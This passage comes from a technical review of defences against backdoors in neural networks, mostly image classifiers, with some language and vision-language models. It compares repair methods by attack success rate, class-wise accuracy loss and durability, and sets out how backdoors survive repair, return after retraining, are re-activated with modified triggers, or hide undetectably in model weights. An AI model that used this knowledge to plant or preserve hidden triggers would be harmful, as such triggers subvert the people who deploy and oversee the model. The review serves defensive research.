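| 20% | 67% | 97% |
| 30% | 54% | 86% |
| 40% | 47% | 55% |

Pruning the first 20% did not lower validity. Pruning another 20% lowered validity by 42 points but the attack success rate (ASR) by only 20 points, so no setting gave an acceptable repair.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* reports that heavier pruning raised, rather than lowered, the ASR of attacks that make objects disappear. This is probably because a damaged detector misses objects whether or not a trigger is present.

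Two repairs of the same neurons can also reduce accuracy by different amounts. In a test on unfair predictions instead of backdoors, Sun and colleagues replaced SHARPEN's usual search with one called RACOS. The average reduction in unfairness rose from 78.05% to 87.40%, but the loss of accuracy also rose, from 1.84% to 3.02%.

Changing less of the network usually preserves more accuracy but leaves more of the backdoor. ProtoPurify made this tradeoff when it started at a deeper layer. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) limits the change much further by repairing a network through a low-rank update to its weights. It adjusts 8,000 to 16,000 parameters, while the whole-network repairs in the comparison adjust 8 to 87 million.

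It preserved clean accuracy better than any other method in the test but left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 19.9%. The median was 9.7%, so a minority of poor repairs raised the average. I-BAU and neural attention distillation reduced the ASR to a similar or lower level, but their clean accuracy fell to 54.6% and 64.5%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Fine-Pruning preserved clean accuracy but left an ASR of about 32%. These figures cover only networks whose target class the low-rank method had identified correctly.

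More clean data can lower the attack success rate (ASR) without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. Hsieh and colleagues tested a fine-tuning method that trains a network to respond alike to clean and triggered pictures. The ASR was 87.17% with 500 pictures and 5.28% with 5,000, while clean accuracy was between 69% and 70% both times. But the accuracy of BaEraser, which makes the network unlearn the trigger by increasing a loss, fell from 59.45% with 500 pictures to 41.81% with 5,000.

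*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that leading repair methods need high-quality clean data from the same distribution as the training data, and work much less well with data from elsewhere. Most published results use clean pictures from the original dataset, so a defender who has to collect new ones will probably face a worse trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy on clean data.

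### How overall accuracy hides losses in single classes

Song and colleagues measure the cost separately for each class. Let A_c be the network's clean accuracy on class c. The change in that class is

R_c = A_c(after repair) − A_c(before repair)

and the class-wise preservation loss keeps only the decreases:

D_c = max(0, −R_c)

If class c has n_c of the N test pictures, overall accuracy changes by

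ΔA = Σ (n_c/N) R_c

With C classes of equal size, every n_c/N is 1/C. If one class loses δ and the others stay the same, then

ΔA = −δ/C

CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures in each of its 100 classes, so if accuracy on one class falls by 25 points, the model makes 25 more mistakes among 10,000 pictures and overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points. If another class gains 25 points, overall accuracy doesn't change.

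Two numbers summarise the losses. The worst-class loss, D_max, is the largest D_c. The tail loss covers the worst-affected classes together:

D_tail = min_η { η + [1/((1 − α)C)] Σ (D_c − η)₊ }

With α set to 0.8, as in most of the study, the tail loss is the average loss over the worst 20% of classes. If that is not a whole number of classes, the last class gets partial weight. Suppose one class in a ten-class problem loses 30 points and the others lose nothing. The worst-class loss is 30 and the tail loss is 15. If a second class loses 28 points, the worst-class loss is still 30 but the tail loss rises to 29.

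### Results across attacks, repairs and networks

Song and colleagues tested six repairs against BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They ran each repair three times, using a new clean sample each time. They chose a repaired version by overall accuracy and their 10% ASR limit, and only then examined individual classes, so the hidden losses come from repairs that pass the usual tests.

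The clearest case is D3 against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-100. The average attack success rate fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but at least one class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy in each of the three runs.

The table gives all the CIFAR-100 results for ResNet18. Each cell shows the change in overall accuracy, the tail loss and the worst-class loss, in percentage points. A dash means no run reached the ASR limit.

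| Repair | BadNets | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.58 / 7.05 / 13.67 | +1.98 / 3.27 / 9.00 | – |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.55 / 6.53 / 16.00 | −1.14 / 9.30 / 15.67 | +5.17 / 3.60 / 9.67 |
| NAD | −8.98 / 21.98 / 30.33 | −3.14 / 13.85 / 19.00 | – |
| ANP | −1.91 / 12.43 / 52.00 | +2.20 / 4.32 / 16.67 | +0.22 / 6.35 / 11.33 |
| I-BAU | −4.60 / 17.25 / 29.00 | −1.46 / 11.73 / 24.50 | −0.69 / 15.88 / 29.50 |
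| D3 | −7.72 / 18.22 / 29.67 | −7.07 / 17.63 / 25.67 | +0.72 / 11.13 / 25.00 |

Across the three datasets, 48 combinations of attack and repair produced a result. Overall accuracy held steady or rose in 27 of them, but in 13 of those 27 the worst-affected class lost at least ten points of accuracy. For example, using I-BAU against the input-aware attack on GTSRB raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points but lowered accuracy on one class by about 25 points.

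Some of the gains that offset these losses may have occurred because some networks were undertrained, as described earlier. The CIFAR-100 network with the input-aware backdoor started at 63.57% accuracy, compared with 69.72% for the one with the WaNet backdoor. Further training on clean data would improve its accuracy on many classes, offsetting losses elsewhere.

Chance probably explains some of the smaller losses. Suppose a repair has no real effect on any class's accuracy, but each picture has a 10% chance of becoming newly wrong and a 10% chance of becoming newly right. With 100 pictures per class, the change in a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The worst of 100 classes would appear to lose about 11 points, and the tail loss would be about 6. Worst-class losses of 9 or 10 points are therefore weak evidence of real damage. Losses of 25 or 52 points are far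 too large to explain this way. The close agreement between the three D3 runs does not rule out chance, because all three started from the same backdoored network and used the same test pictures.

The pattern also appears in other settings, though its size varies. On CIFAR-100, changing the target class raised the tail loss for I-BAU against the input-aware attack from 15.88 to 22.05 points. For D3 against BadNets, the tail loss was 18.22 points on ResNet18 and 4.63 on VGG19-BN, so the result on one network is a poor guide to the result on another.

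On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues also tried two attacks that keep the training labels correct. The worst-affected class lost 13.80 points in one of the four cases and less than three points in the other three.

### Which classes suffer

The target class is often not the one that repair harms most. In 36 of the 48 combinations, it was not the worst-affected class in any run. Against WaNet on GTSRB, the target class lost nothing under any repair, but other classes lost up to 16.39 points.

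ANP is the main exception. Against BadNets on CIFAR-100, the class that lost 52 points was the target, and on CIFAR-10 the target lost 15.53 points while no other class lost more than about two. This fits the shared-neuron explanation, since a neuron that pushes triggered pictures towards the target class may also help the network recognise real members of it. But ANP did not harm the target class at all on GTSRB, so even this method does not consistently harm it.

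The worst-affected classes also vary from repair to repair. Song and colleagues compared the worst-affected 20% of classes under different repairs of the same network, using the Jaccard index. The median was 0.22, and individual pairs of repairs ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. Two random sets of 20 classes out of 100 would share about four and score about 0.11, so the repairs typically agreed only a little more than chance.

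The damage was mostly confined to a few classes on GTSRB, but often affected many more on the other two datasets. A defender cannot use the attack's target or the results of another repair to predict which classes will be damaged, and so has to measure all of them.

### Whether repairing fewer layers would help

No study appears to have compared layer-limited and whole-network repair on class-wise loss. Song and colleagues' fine-tuning changed the whole network, while their D3 method applied its distance term to the last layer. The two methods also have different training objectives, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of limiting repair to certain layers.

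Leaving most layers unchanged limits drift, which should protect classes unrelated to the backdoor. But later layers contain features specific to particular classes, so a strong change there could destroy one class outright. The bird experiment is an example, since the edit changed only the later half of the network. The edited network kept about 65% overall accuracy, against 52.57% after ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pictures, but the fine-tuned network still recognised 33.86% of birds. The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the choice of layers.

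Yang and colleagues provide some related evidence from networks that had not been backdoored but had learned to rely on a misleading logo in one class of pictures. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures of that class without the logo. It was 94.42% before repair and 94.30% after they edited the chosen layers with 20 pairs of pictures. Fine-tuning only the last convolutional layer lowered it to 88.97%, and P-ClArC, which suppresses the logo's effect inside the network, lowered it to 16.89%, although P-ClArC's overall accuracy was still 88.29%. All three methods leave most of the network's weights unchanged, but accuracy on this class fell by anywhere from 0.12 to about 78 points, so restricting a repair to part of the network is evidently not enough to protect a class.

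Choosing the layer well may still help. Yang and colleagues tested this on pictures of land birds and water birds, where the background misleads the network. Accuracy on the group the network classified worst rose from 62.90% to 66.84% when they edited the last layer and to 69.18% when they edited the chosen layers, while overall accuracy stayed at about 87.7%. However, the edit was meant to help pictures with misleading backgrounds, so the result doesn't show what happens to classes that a repair isn't meant to change.

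The experiment proposed earlier, which compares fine-tuning the suspect layer, a random layer of similar size and the whole network, could settle the question with a few additions. The experimenters would compare worst-class and tail losses at the same ASR and overall accuracy. They would use half the test pictures to find the worst-affected classes and the other half to measure the losses, because using the same pictures for both exaggerates the worst class's loss. They would also repeat the procedure on several separately trained backdoored networks.

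If the suspect layer gave smaller class losses than both alternatives, that would be a new argument for locating the backdoor first. If the random layer did equally well, the benefit would come from changing fewer weights.

### What a fair report of a repair includes

A report should give the ASR and overall accuracy before and after repair, along with the worst-class and tail losses, which the first two measures can hide. In the D3 case above, the ASR fell from 86.25% to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose from 63.57% to 64.29%, but the worst 20% of classes lost an average of 11.13 points of accuracy, and the worst class lost 24 to 26 points.

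Repeated runs matter even more for the ASR than for accuracy. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. They recommend reporting the spread as well as the average. Researchers should also report how many runs failed. NAD reached the ASR limit in only one of its three runs against WaNet on CIFAR-100, so its figures in the table come from that run alone.

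Abad and colleagues also recommend running the repair on a network without a backdoor, since defenders will sometimes repair one unknowingly. On clean CIFAR-100 networks, average accuracy was 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU. They used each method's default settings, and tuning might have improved I-BAU's result. Running time should also be reported, but only about 5% of the papers they surveyed gave it.

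For language models, the equivalent of clean accuracy is answer quality, with and without the trigger. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports both for an AI search agent with a backdoor in its retriever, the component that finds documents. Before repair, the agent's F1 score, which compares its answers with the correct ones, was 53.99% without the trigger and 25.62% with it.

The researchers fine-tuned the retriever on 27,500 clean examples, with and without first pruning 30% of it. On the HotpotQA questions, the gap between ordinary and triggered answers was still 28.64 to 30.05 points. They also planted their own backdoor and then removed it, hoping to remove the attacker's too. Their own backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero, but the attacker's backdoor survived, so testing only the defender's trigger would have made the repair look perfect.

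A model can also have a low ASR and still give useless answers, as the earlier tests that counted good answers showed for fixed refusals. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that answer questions about pictures. Defences that alter the pixels typically reduce answer quality on triggered pictures to almost zero. The paper's own method instead discards the parts of the picture that attract suspicious attention inside the model. It reduced the ASR to almost zero and kept answers to triggered pictures nearly as good as answers to clean ones, but in this test the defender was assumed to distinguish triggered pictures from clean ones perfectly.

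## Whether removal lasts and what the defender must already have

An ASR near zero shows that the attacker's original trigger has stopped working, but much of the backdoor may still be in the weights, where later training could revive it. Most repairs also assume that the defender already has a resource such as clean data, an example of the trigger or a clean copy of the network, which limits who can use these repairs.

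### Backdoors that return after repair

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repaired image classifiers had lost their backdoors. They briefly retrained each network on a small set of pictures, a few of which contained the trigger, and did the same to networks that had never had a backdoor. The clean networks learned almost nothing from so few examples, so if a repaired network quickly regains its backdoor, the repair must have left part of it behind.

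All five repairs the researchers tried failed this test, although each had first achieved a low attack success rate (ASR). The average ASR rose back to about 82% in models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and about 85% in those repaired with feature shift tuning (FST), a method some of the same researchers had invented. In a second test, which left the repaired weights unchanged, the ASR rose by an average of 66.13 percentage points.

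The one repair that lasted was fine-tuning on pictures with the attacker's real trigger and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned, this left a ResNet-18 with an average ASR of 1.34%, which rose only to 2.22% after the retraining. Few defenders could do this, but the result shows that lasting removal is possible.

To find out why the other repairs failed, Min and colleagues measured the ASR along the straight line from the backdoored weights W₀ (t = 0) to the repaired weights (t = 1), much as in the D3 experiment. As t decreased from 1, the ASR for the ordinary repairs rose above 20% when t was just under 0.5. For the repair with the real trigger, it stayed low until t was below 0.2. They conclude that ordinary repairs stop too soon, at weights that work but are still close to the backdoored ones.

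Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), trains on clean pictures and on pictures with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. At each step it computes the gradient at a point slightly nearer the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to the current weights W:

min_W L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖)

Suppose W₀ is (0, 0), W is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.5. The distance between W₀ and W is 5, so the method computes the gradient at (2.7, 3.6) and uses it to update W.

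In the CIFAR-10 test above, PAM reduced the average ASR to 2.24%, which rose to 4.55% after retraining, and lowered clean accuracy from 94.57% to 92.68%. It did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR rose from 1.56% to 7.48% after retraining and the repair lowered accuracy by almost five points. The researchers used different values of ρ for different attacks. A defender who does not know the attack would have to choose ρ by watching clean accuracy, as the researchers recommend.

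A later study by a different team found PAM much less durable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar retraining test on ResNet-18 networks with ten different backdoors. The table gives averages in per cent. Before repair, clean accuracy was 90.32% and the ASR was 97.00%.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
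|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| RNP (another pruning method) | 84.59 | 27.22 | 52.98 |
| SAU (adversarial training) | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |

BI-BAU, the team's own method, generates altered pictures that activate the backdoor's features but keep their original content, then trains the network to label them correctly. Its repair was the most durable among the methods that don't need the real trigger, but it lowered clean accuracy by about six points.

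Harder attacks explain only part of the difference in PAM's results. Both teams tested BadNets, and its ASR after retraining was 58.10% in the 2026 study and 3.90% in the earlier one. The details of the set-up evidently matter a great deal, so one good result after retraining is weak evidence that a repair will last. Even the repair that used the real trigger did not always last. After it, the ASR of Refool, an attack that disguises its trigger as a reflection, rose from 2.60% to 70.80%.

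### Dormant backdoors

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the remains of the backdoor inside the network. They took the neurons most involved in the backdoor and compared their activations on triggered pictures in the backdoored network A, the repaired network D and a clean network C. If S_l(D, A) is the similarity between D and A at layer l, the backdoor existence coefficient over N layers is

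BEC = (1/N) Σ_l [S_l(D, A) − S_l(C, A)] / [1 − S_l(C, A)]

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. If the repaired network has a similarity of 0.8 at a given layer and the clean network has 0.3, the repaired network's coefficient at that layer is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

The coefficient stayed well above zero in networks whose ASR had fallen almost to zero. It was especially high after FST, which had cut the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.26% to 2.40%. The researchers think this is because FST resets the classifier, which interrupts the backdoor without changing the earlier features much. The coefficient was lower after I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, three repairs that resemble adversarial training.

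They also tested whether a modified trigger would work where the original failed. When they had full access to the weights, the modified trigger succeeded on an average of 93.92% of pictures in repaired CIFAR-10 networks. This is weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because small, well-chosen changes to a picture can fool most classifiers, and the same procedure succeeded on 85.00% of pictures in clean networks. The Tiny ImageNet results are stronger evidence that some of the backdoor remained, since the rates were 71.04% for repaired networks and 39.76% for clean ones.

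### Whether repairing one layer makes recovery easier

None of these three studies tested a repair confined to one layer, so it is an open question whether the backdoor is easier to recover after such a repair.

The existence coefficient cannot be used to answer this question. In a network where each layer takes input only from the layer before it, repairing layer k does not change the activations of any earlier layer, so each of those layers contributes a full 1 to the sum. Repairing only the last of ten layers therefore gives a coefficient of about 0.9 or more, however well the repair works.

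One-layer repairs may plausibly be more fragile. Later training could reconnect the untouched layers to the output, as noted earlier, and a small edit leaves the weights close to the backdoored ones, which Min and colleagues blame for quick recovery of the backdoor. However, FT-SAM and SAU can both alter the whole network, and neither prevented recovery.

FST is the nearest available case, although it also trains the earlier layers. When the 2024 team could only query the network, its modified triggers succeeded on 55.27% of pictures after FST, about the same as the 56.98% for clean networks. But FST failed the retraining test badly. Breaking the connection near the output may therefore protect a network whose weights stay fixed but give little protection to one that is trained further. Adding a retraining step to the single-layer fine-tuning experiment proposed earlier would test this.

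### What each method requires

The table lists what the defender needs for some of the main repairs. The picture counts come from the main or most typical tests, and several methods also work with fewer pictures.

| Method | Clean data | Triggered inputs | Other networks | Attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 500 pictures | None | None | Not needed |
| FST | 1,000 pictures | None | None | Not needed |
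| D3 | 2,500 pictures | None | None | Not needed |
| Logit-margin repulsion | 1% of the training set | None | None | Inferred, if there is only one |
| PAD-FT | 2,500 pictures picked from the poisoned training set | None | None | Not needed |
| Rank-one layer edit | Ordinary pictures for the layer statistics, labelled ones to check accuracy | At least one, with its clean original | None | Visible from the triggered example |
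| SHARPEN | 1,000 pictures from the test set | Yes | The network before the attack | Needed |
| ProtoPurify | Datasets for simulating attacks | Only simulated ones | The clean base model and a pool of simulated backdoored models | Not needed |
| Head removal or vector subtraction | Clean prompts | Yes | None | Needed to rank the heads |
| OrthoPurify | 64 examples | None | The public pretrained weights | Not needed |

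The fine-tuning methods ask for little, but they don't tell the defender where the backdoor is.

OrthoPurify reduces the need for a clean reference model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the Yang team behind the rank-one edit) designed it for models that answer questions about pictures, in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. The defender takes the public weights from which the suspect model was fine-tuned and trains them for eight steps on 64 clean examples. This is too little training to produce a finished model, but it shows the main directions in which training on clean data would move the weights. OrthoPurify compares these with the directions in which the suspect model's weights moved, and removes any of the suspect model's directions that differ by more than 50 degrees.

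In all 24 main tests, the ASR fell to 0%. Performance on clean inputs usually changed little, although in one case accuracy on visual questions fell from 70.18% to 61.39%. The suspicious directions found after two training steps had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model. A briefly trained substitute might also work for SHARPEN's layer scores, provided the public starting weights are clean.

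A substitute made from the suspect network is riskier. When Xu and colleagues ran neural attention distillation (NAD), it at first failed in all 14 cases because fine-tuning had left the backdoor in the teacher. With a teacher that had lost the backdoor, it succeeded in 13 of the 14.

The quality of the reference also affects how clearly a backdoor stands out. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks tokens as possible triggers by comparing a fine-tuned language model with a reference. One of the real trigger tokens, "protocol", ranked first in all three models tested when the reference was a twin trained from the same random seed without the backdoor, but first, third and fifth when the reference was only the base model.

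### Obtaining triggered inputs

A defender without an example of the trigger can try to reconstruct one. For each class, Neural Cleanse, an early method, searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign pictures of other classes to that class. If one class needs an unusually small change, it is probably the backdoor's target, and the change is an estimate of the trigger.

This works well for patches, but blended and warped triggers cover the whole image and are easy to miss. In the 2024 tests by Zhu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse cut the ASR of BadNets from 93.79% to 2.01% but left the ASR of four of the seven attacks, including Blend and WaNet, unchanged, presumably because it found nothing to repair.

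A good reconstruction of the trigger can be nearly as useful as the real one. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs triggers for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and then fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled pictures that contain the reconstructed trigger. This reduced the ASR of one attack from 98.48% to 7.61% and lowered accuracy only from 81.76% to 81.35%.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) suggests how a defender could repair a language model without the attacker's trigger. Training a model to drop one known backdoor also removed others, so a defender could plant their own backdoor and then remove it. Locphylax relies on a similar effect, but the backdoored search agent described earlier kept the attacker's backdoor after the same kind of treatment.

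The defender can also wait for the attacker to use the trigger and flag suspicious inputs, but real attacks may be rare. In one test described earlier, the detector of Jebreel and colleagues caught 99.99% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 6.23% of clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures contain the trigger, it would flag all 100 along with about 617 clean pictures, so only 14% of the flagged pictures would contain the trigger. Taking just the few most suspicious pictures, as the Shapley-based pruning method does, should give a sample with a higher share of triggered ones.

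### How these errors reach the layer score

A reconstructed trigger may produce the same output as the real trigger through different channels. Suppose the real trigger raises the "airplane" score by 5 through one channel, and the reconstruction raises it by 5 through another. A defender who computes attributions from the reconstruction would prune the second channel, which stops the reconstruction but leaves the real trigger working. If the defender then measures the ASR with the reconstruction, the backdoor will appear to be fully removed.

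Such differences seem to affect whether a repair lasts. In the durability tests, networks repaired by BTI-DBF, which trains on reconstructed triggers, quickly regained their backdoors, unlike those repaired with the real trigger. Min and colleagues conclude that current reconstructions miss some of the backdoor's features.

False alarms can change the ranking of the layers. Suppose the real trigger shifts the average activations by 4 at layer A and 3 at layer B, so that A ranks first. Now suppose a quarter of the flagged pictures are clean but unusual, and differ from ordinary pictures by 0 at A and 6 at B, in the same direction as the trigger's shift. The measured shift is then 0.75 × 4 = 3 at A and 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.75 at B, so B ranks first and the defender repairs the wrong layer.

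The detector can also bias which layers are chosen for repair. A detector that examines layers 7 to 9 flags pictures that look odd in those layers, so a distance score computed on the flagged pictures will tend to favour the same layers, whether or not they are the best to repair.

A wrong guess about the target class is worse, because the attributions then explain the score of a class the attacker did not choose. *LoRA as Oracle* identifies the target class in just over 86% of cases, so about one defender in seven would start with the wrong class.

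### Where the clean data comes from

Nearly every method needs clean data, and Wei and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* that its source matters.

Xu and colleagues found a related problem in their own experiments, where the defender drew clean data from the same pool that the attacker used to plant the backdoor. When the defender used separate data, which is more realistic, successful repairs in their main CIFAR tests fell from 47 of 48 to 37. Fine-Pruning of the last convolutional layer went from 18 successes in 32 to none, and it never brought the attack success rate below 5%, however many channels they pruned. Because this method prunes a layer chosen in advance, the result suggests that layer-limited repair may be especially vulnerable to this problem, though the evidence comes from one rather weak method.

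The amount of clean data matters too. When Xu and colleagues increased only that amount, the accuracy loss they measured for Fine-Pruning shrank steadily to zero, while the part of the loss due to removing the backdoor was always within half a point of zero. Some of the accuracy loss in published tests may therefore come from a shortage of clean data.

The layer scores and edits also use clean data directly. In the earlier rank-one edit example, the clean frog's output shifted by only 0.6 because the matrix C recorded green skin as common. If the pictures came from a source where green skin was as rare as the trigger, the shift would be 1.5, and the score used to choose the layer would depend on the same unrepresentative C.

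OrthoPurify brought the attack success rate close to zero with clean examples from three sources, including a different task. It may depend less on the exact content of these examples than other methods do, because it uses them only to find the general directions of training on clean data.

### Backdoors that leave no usable signature

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in computational complexity, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a practical image classifier so that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the classifier's weights from those of a clean network.

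This limits layer scoring. If some quickly computed score were reliably higher in one layer of the backdoored network than in the same layer of clean ones, it could be used to detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. A defender who has only the weights could still rank the layers by score, but against such an attack the ranking would contain no reliable information about the backdoor.

The theorem does not cover a defender who has obtained real triggered inputs. The defender can use them to see how the trigger changes the activations, so attribution and patching might still find a useful layer. For this kind of attack, an example of the trigger helps the defender more than a better method for analyzing the weights.

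A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable. A defender could repair every downloaded network without first checking it for a backdoor, and Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on repairs of this kind. Ordinary fine-tuning is not yet good enough, because it reduced their attack's success rate much more in some networks than in others.
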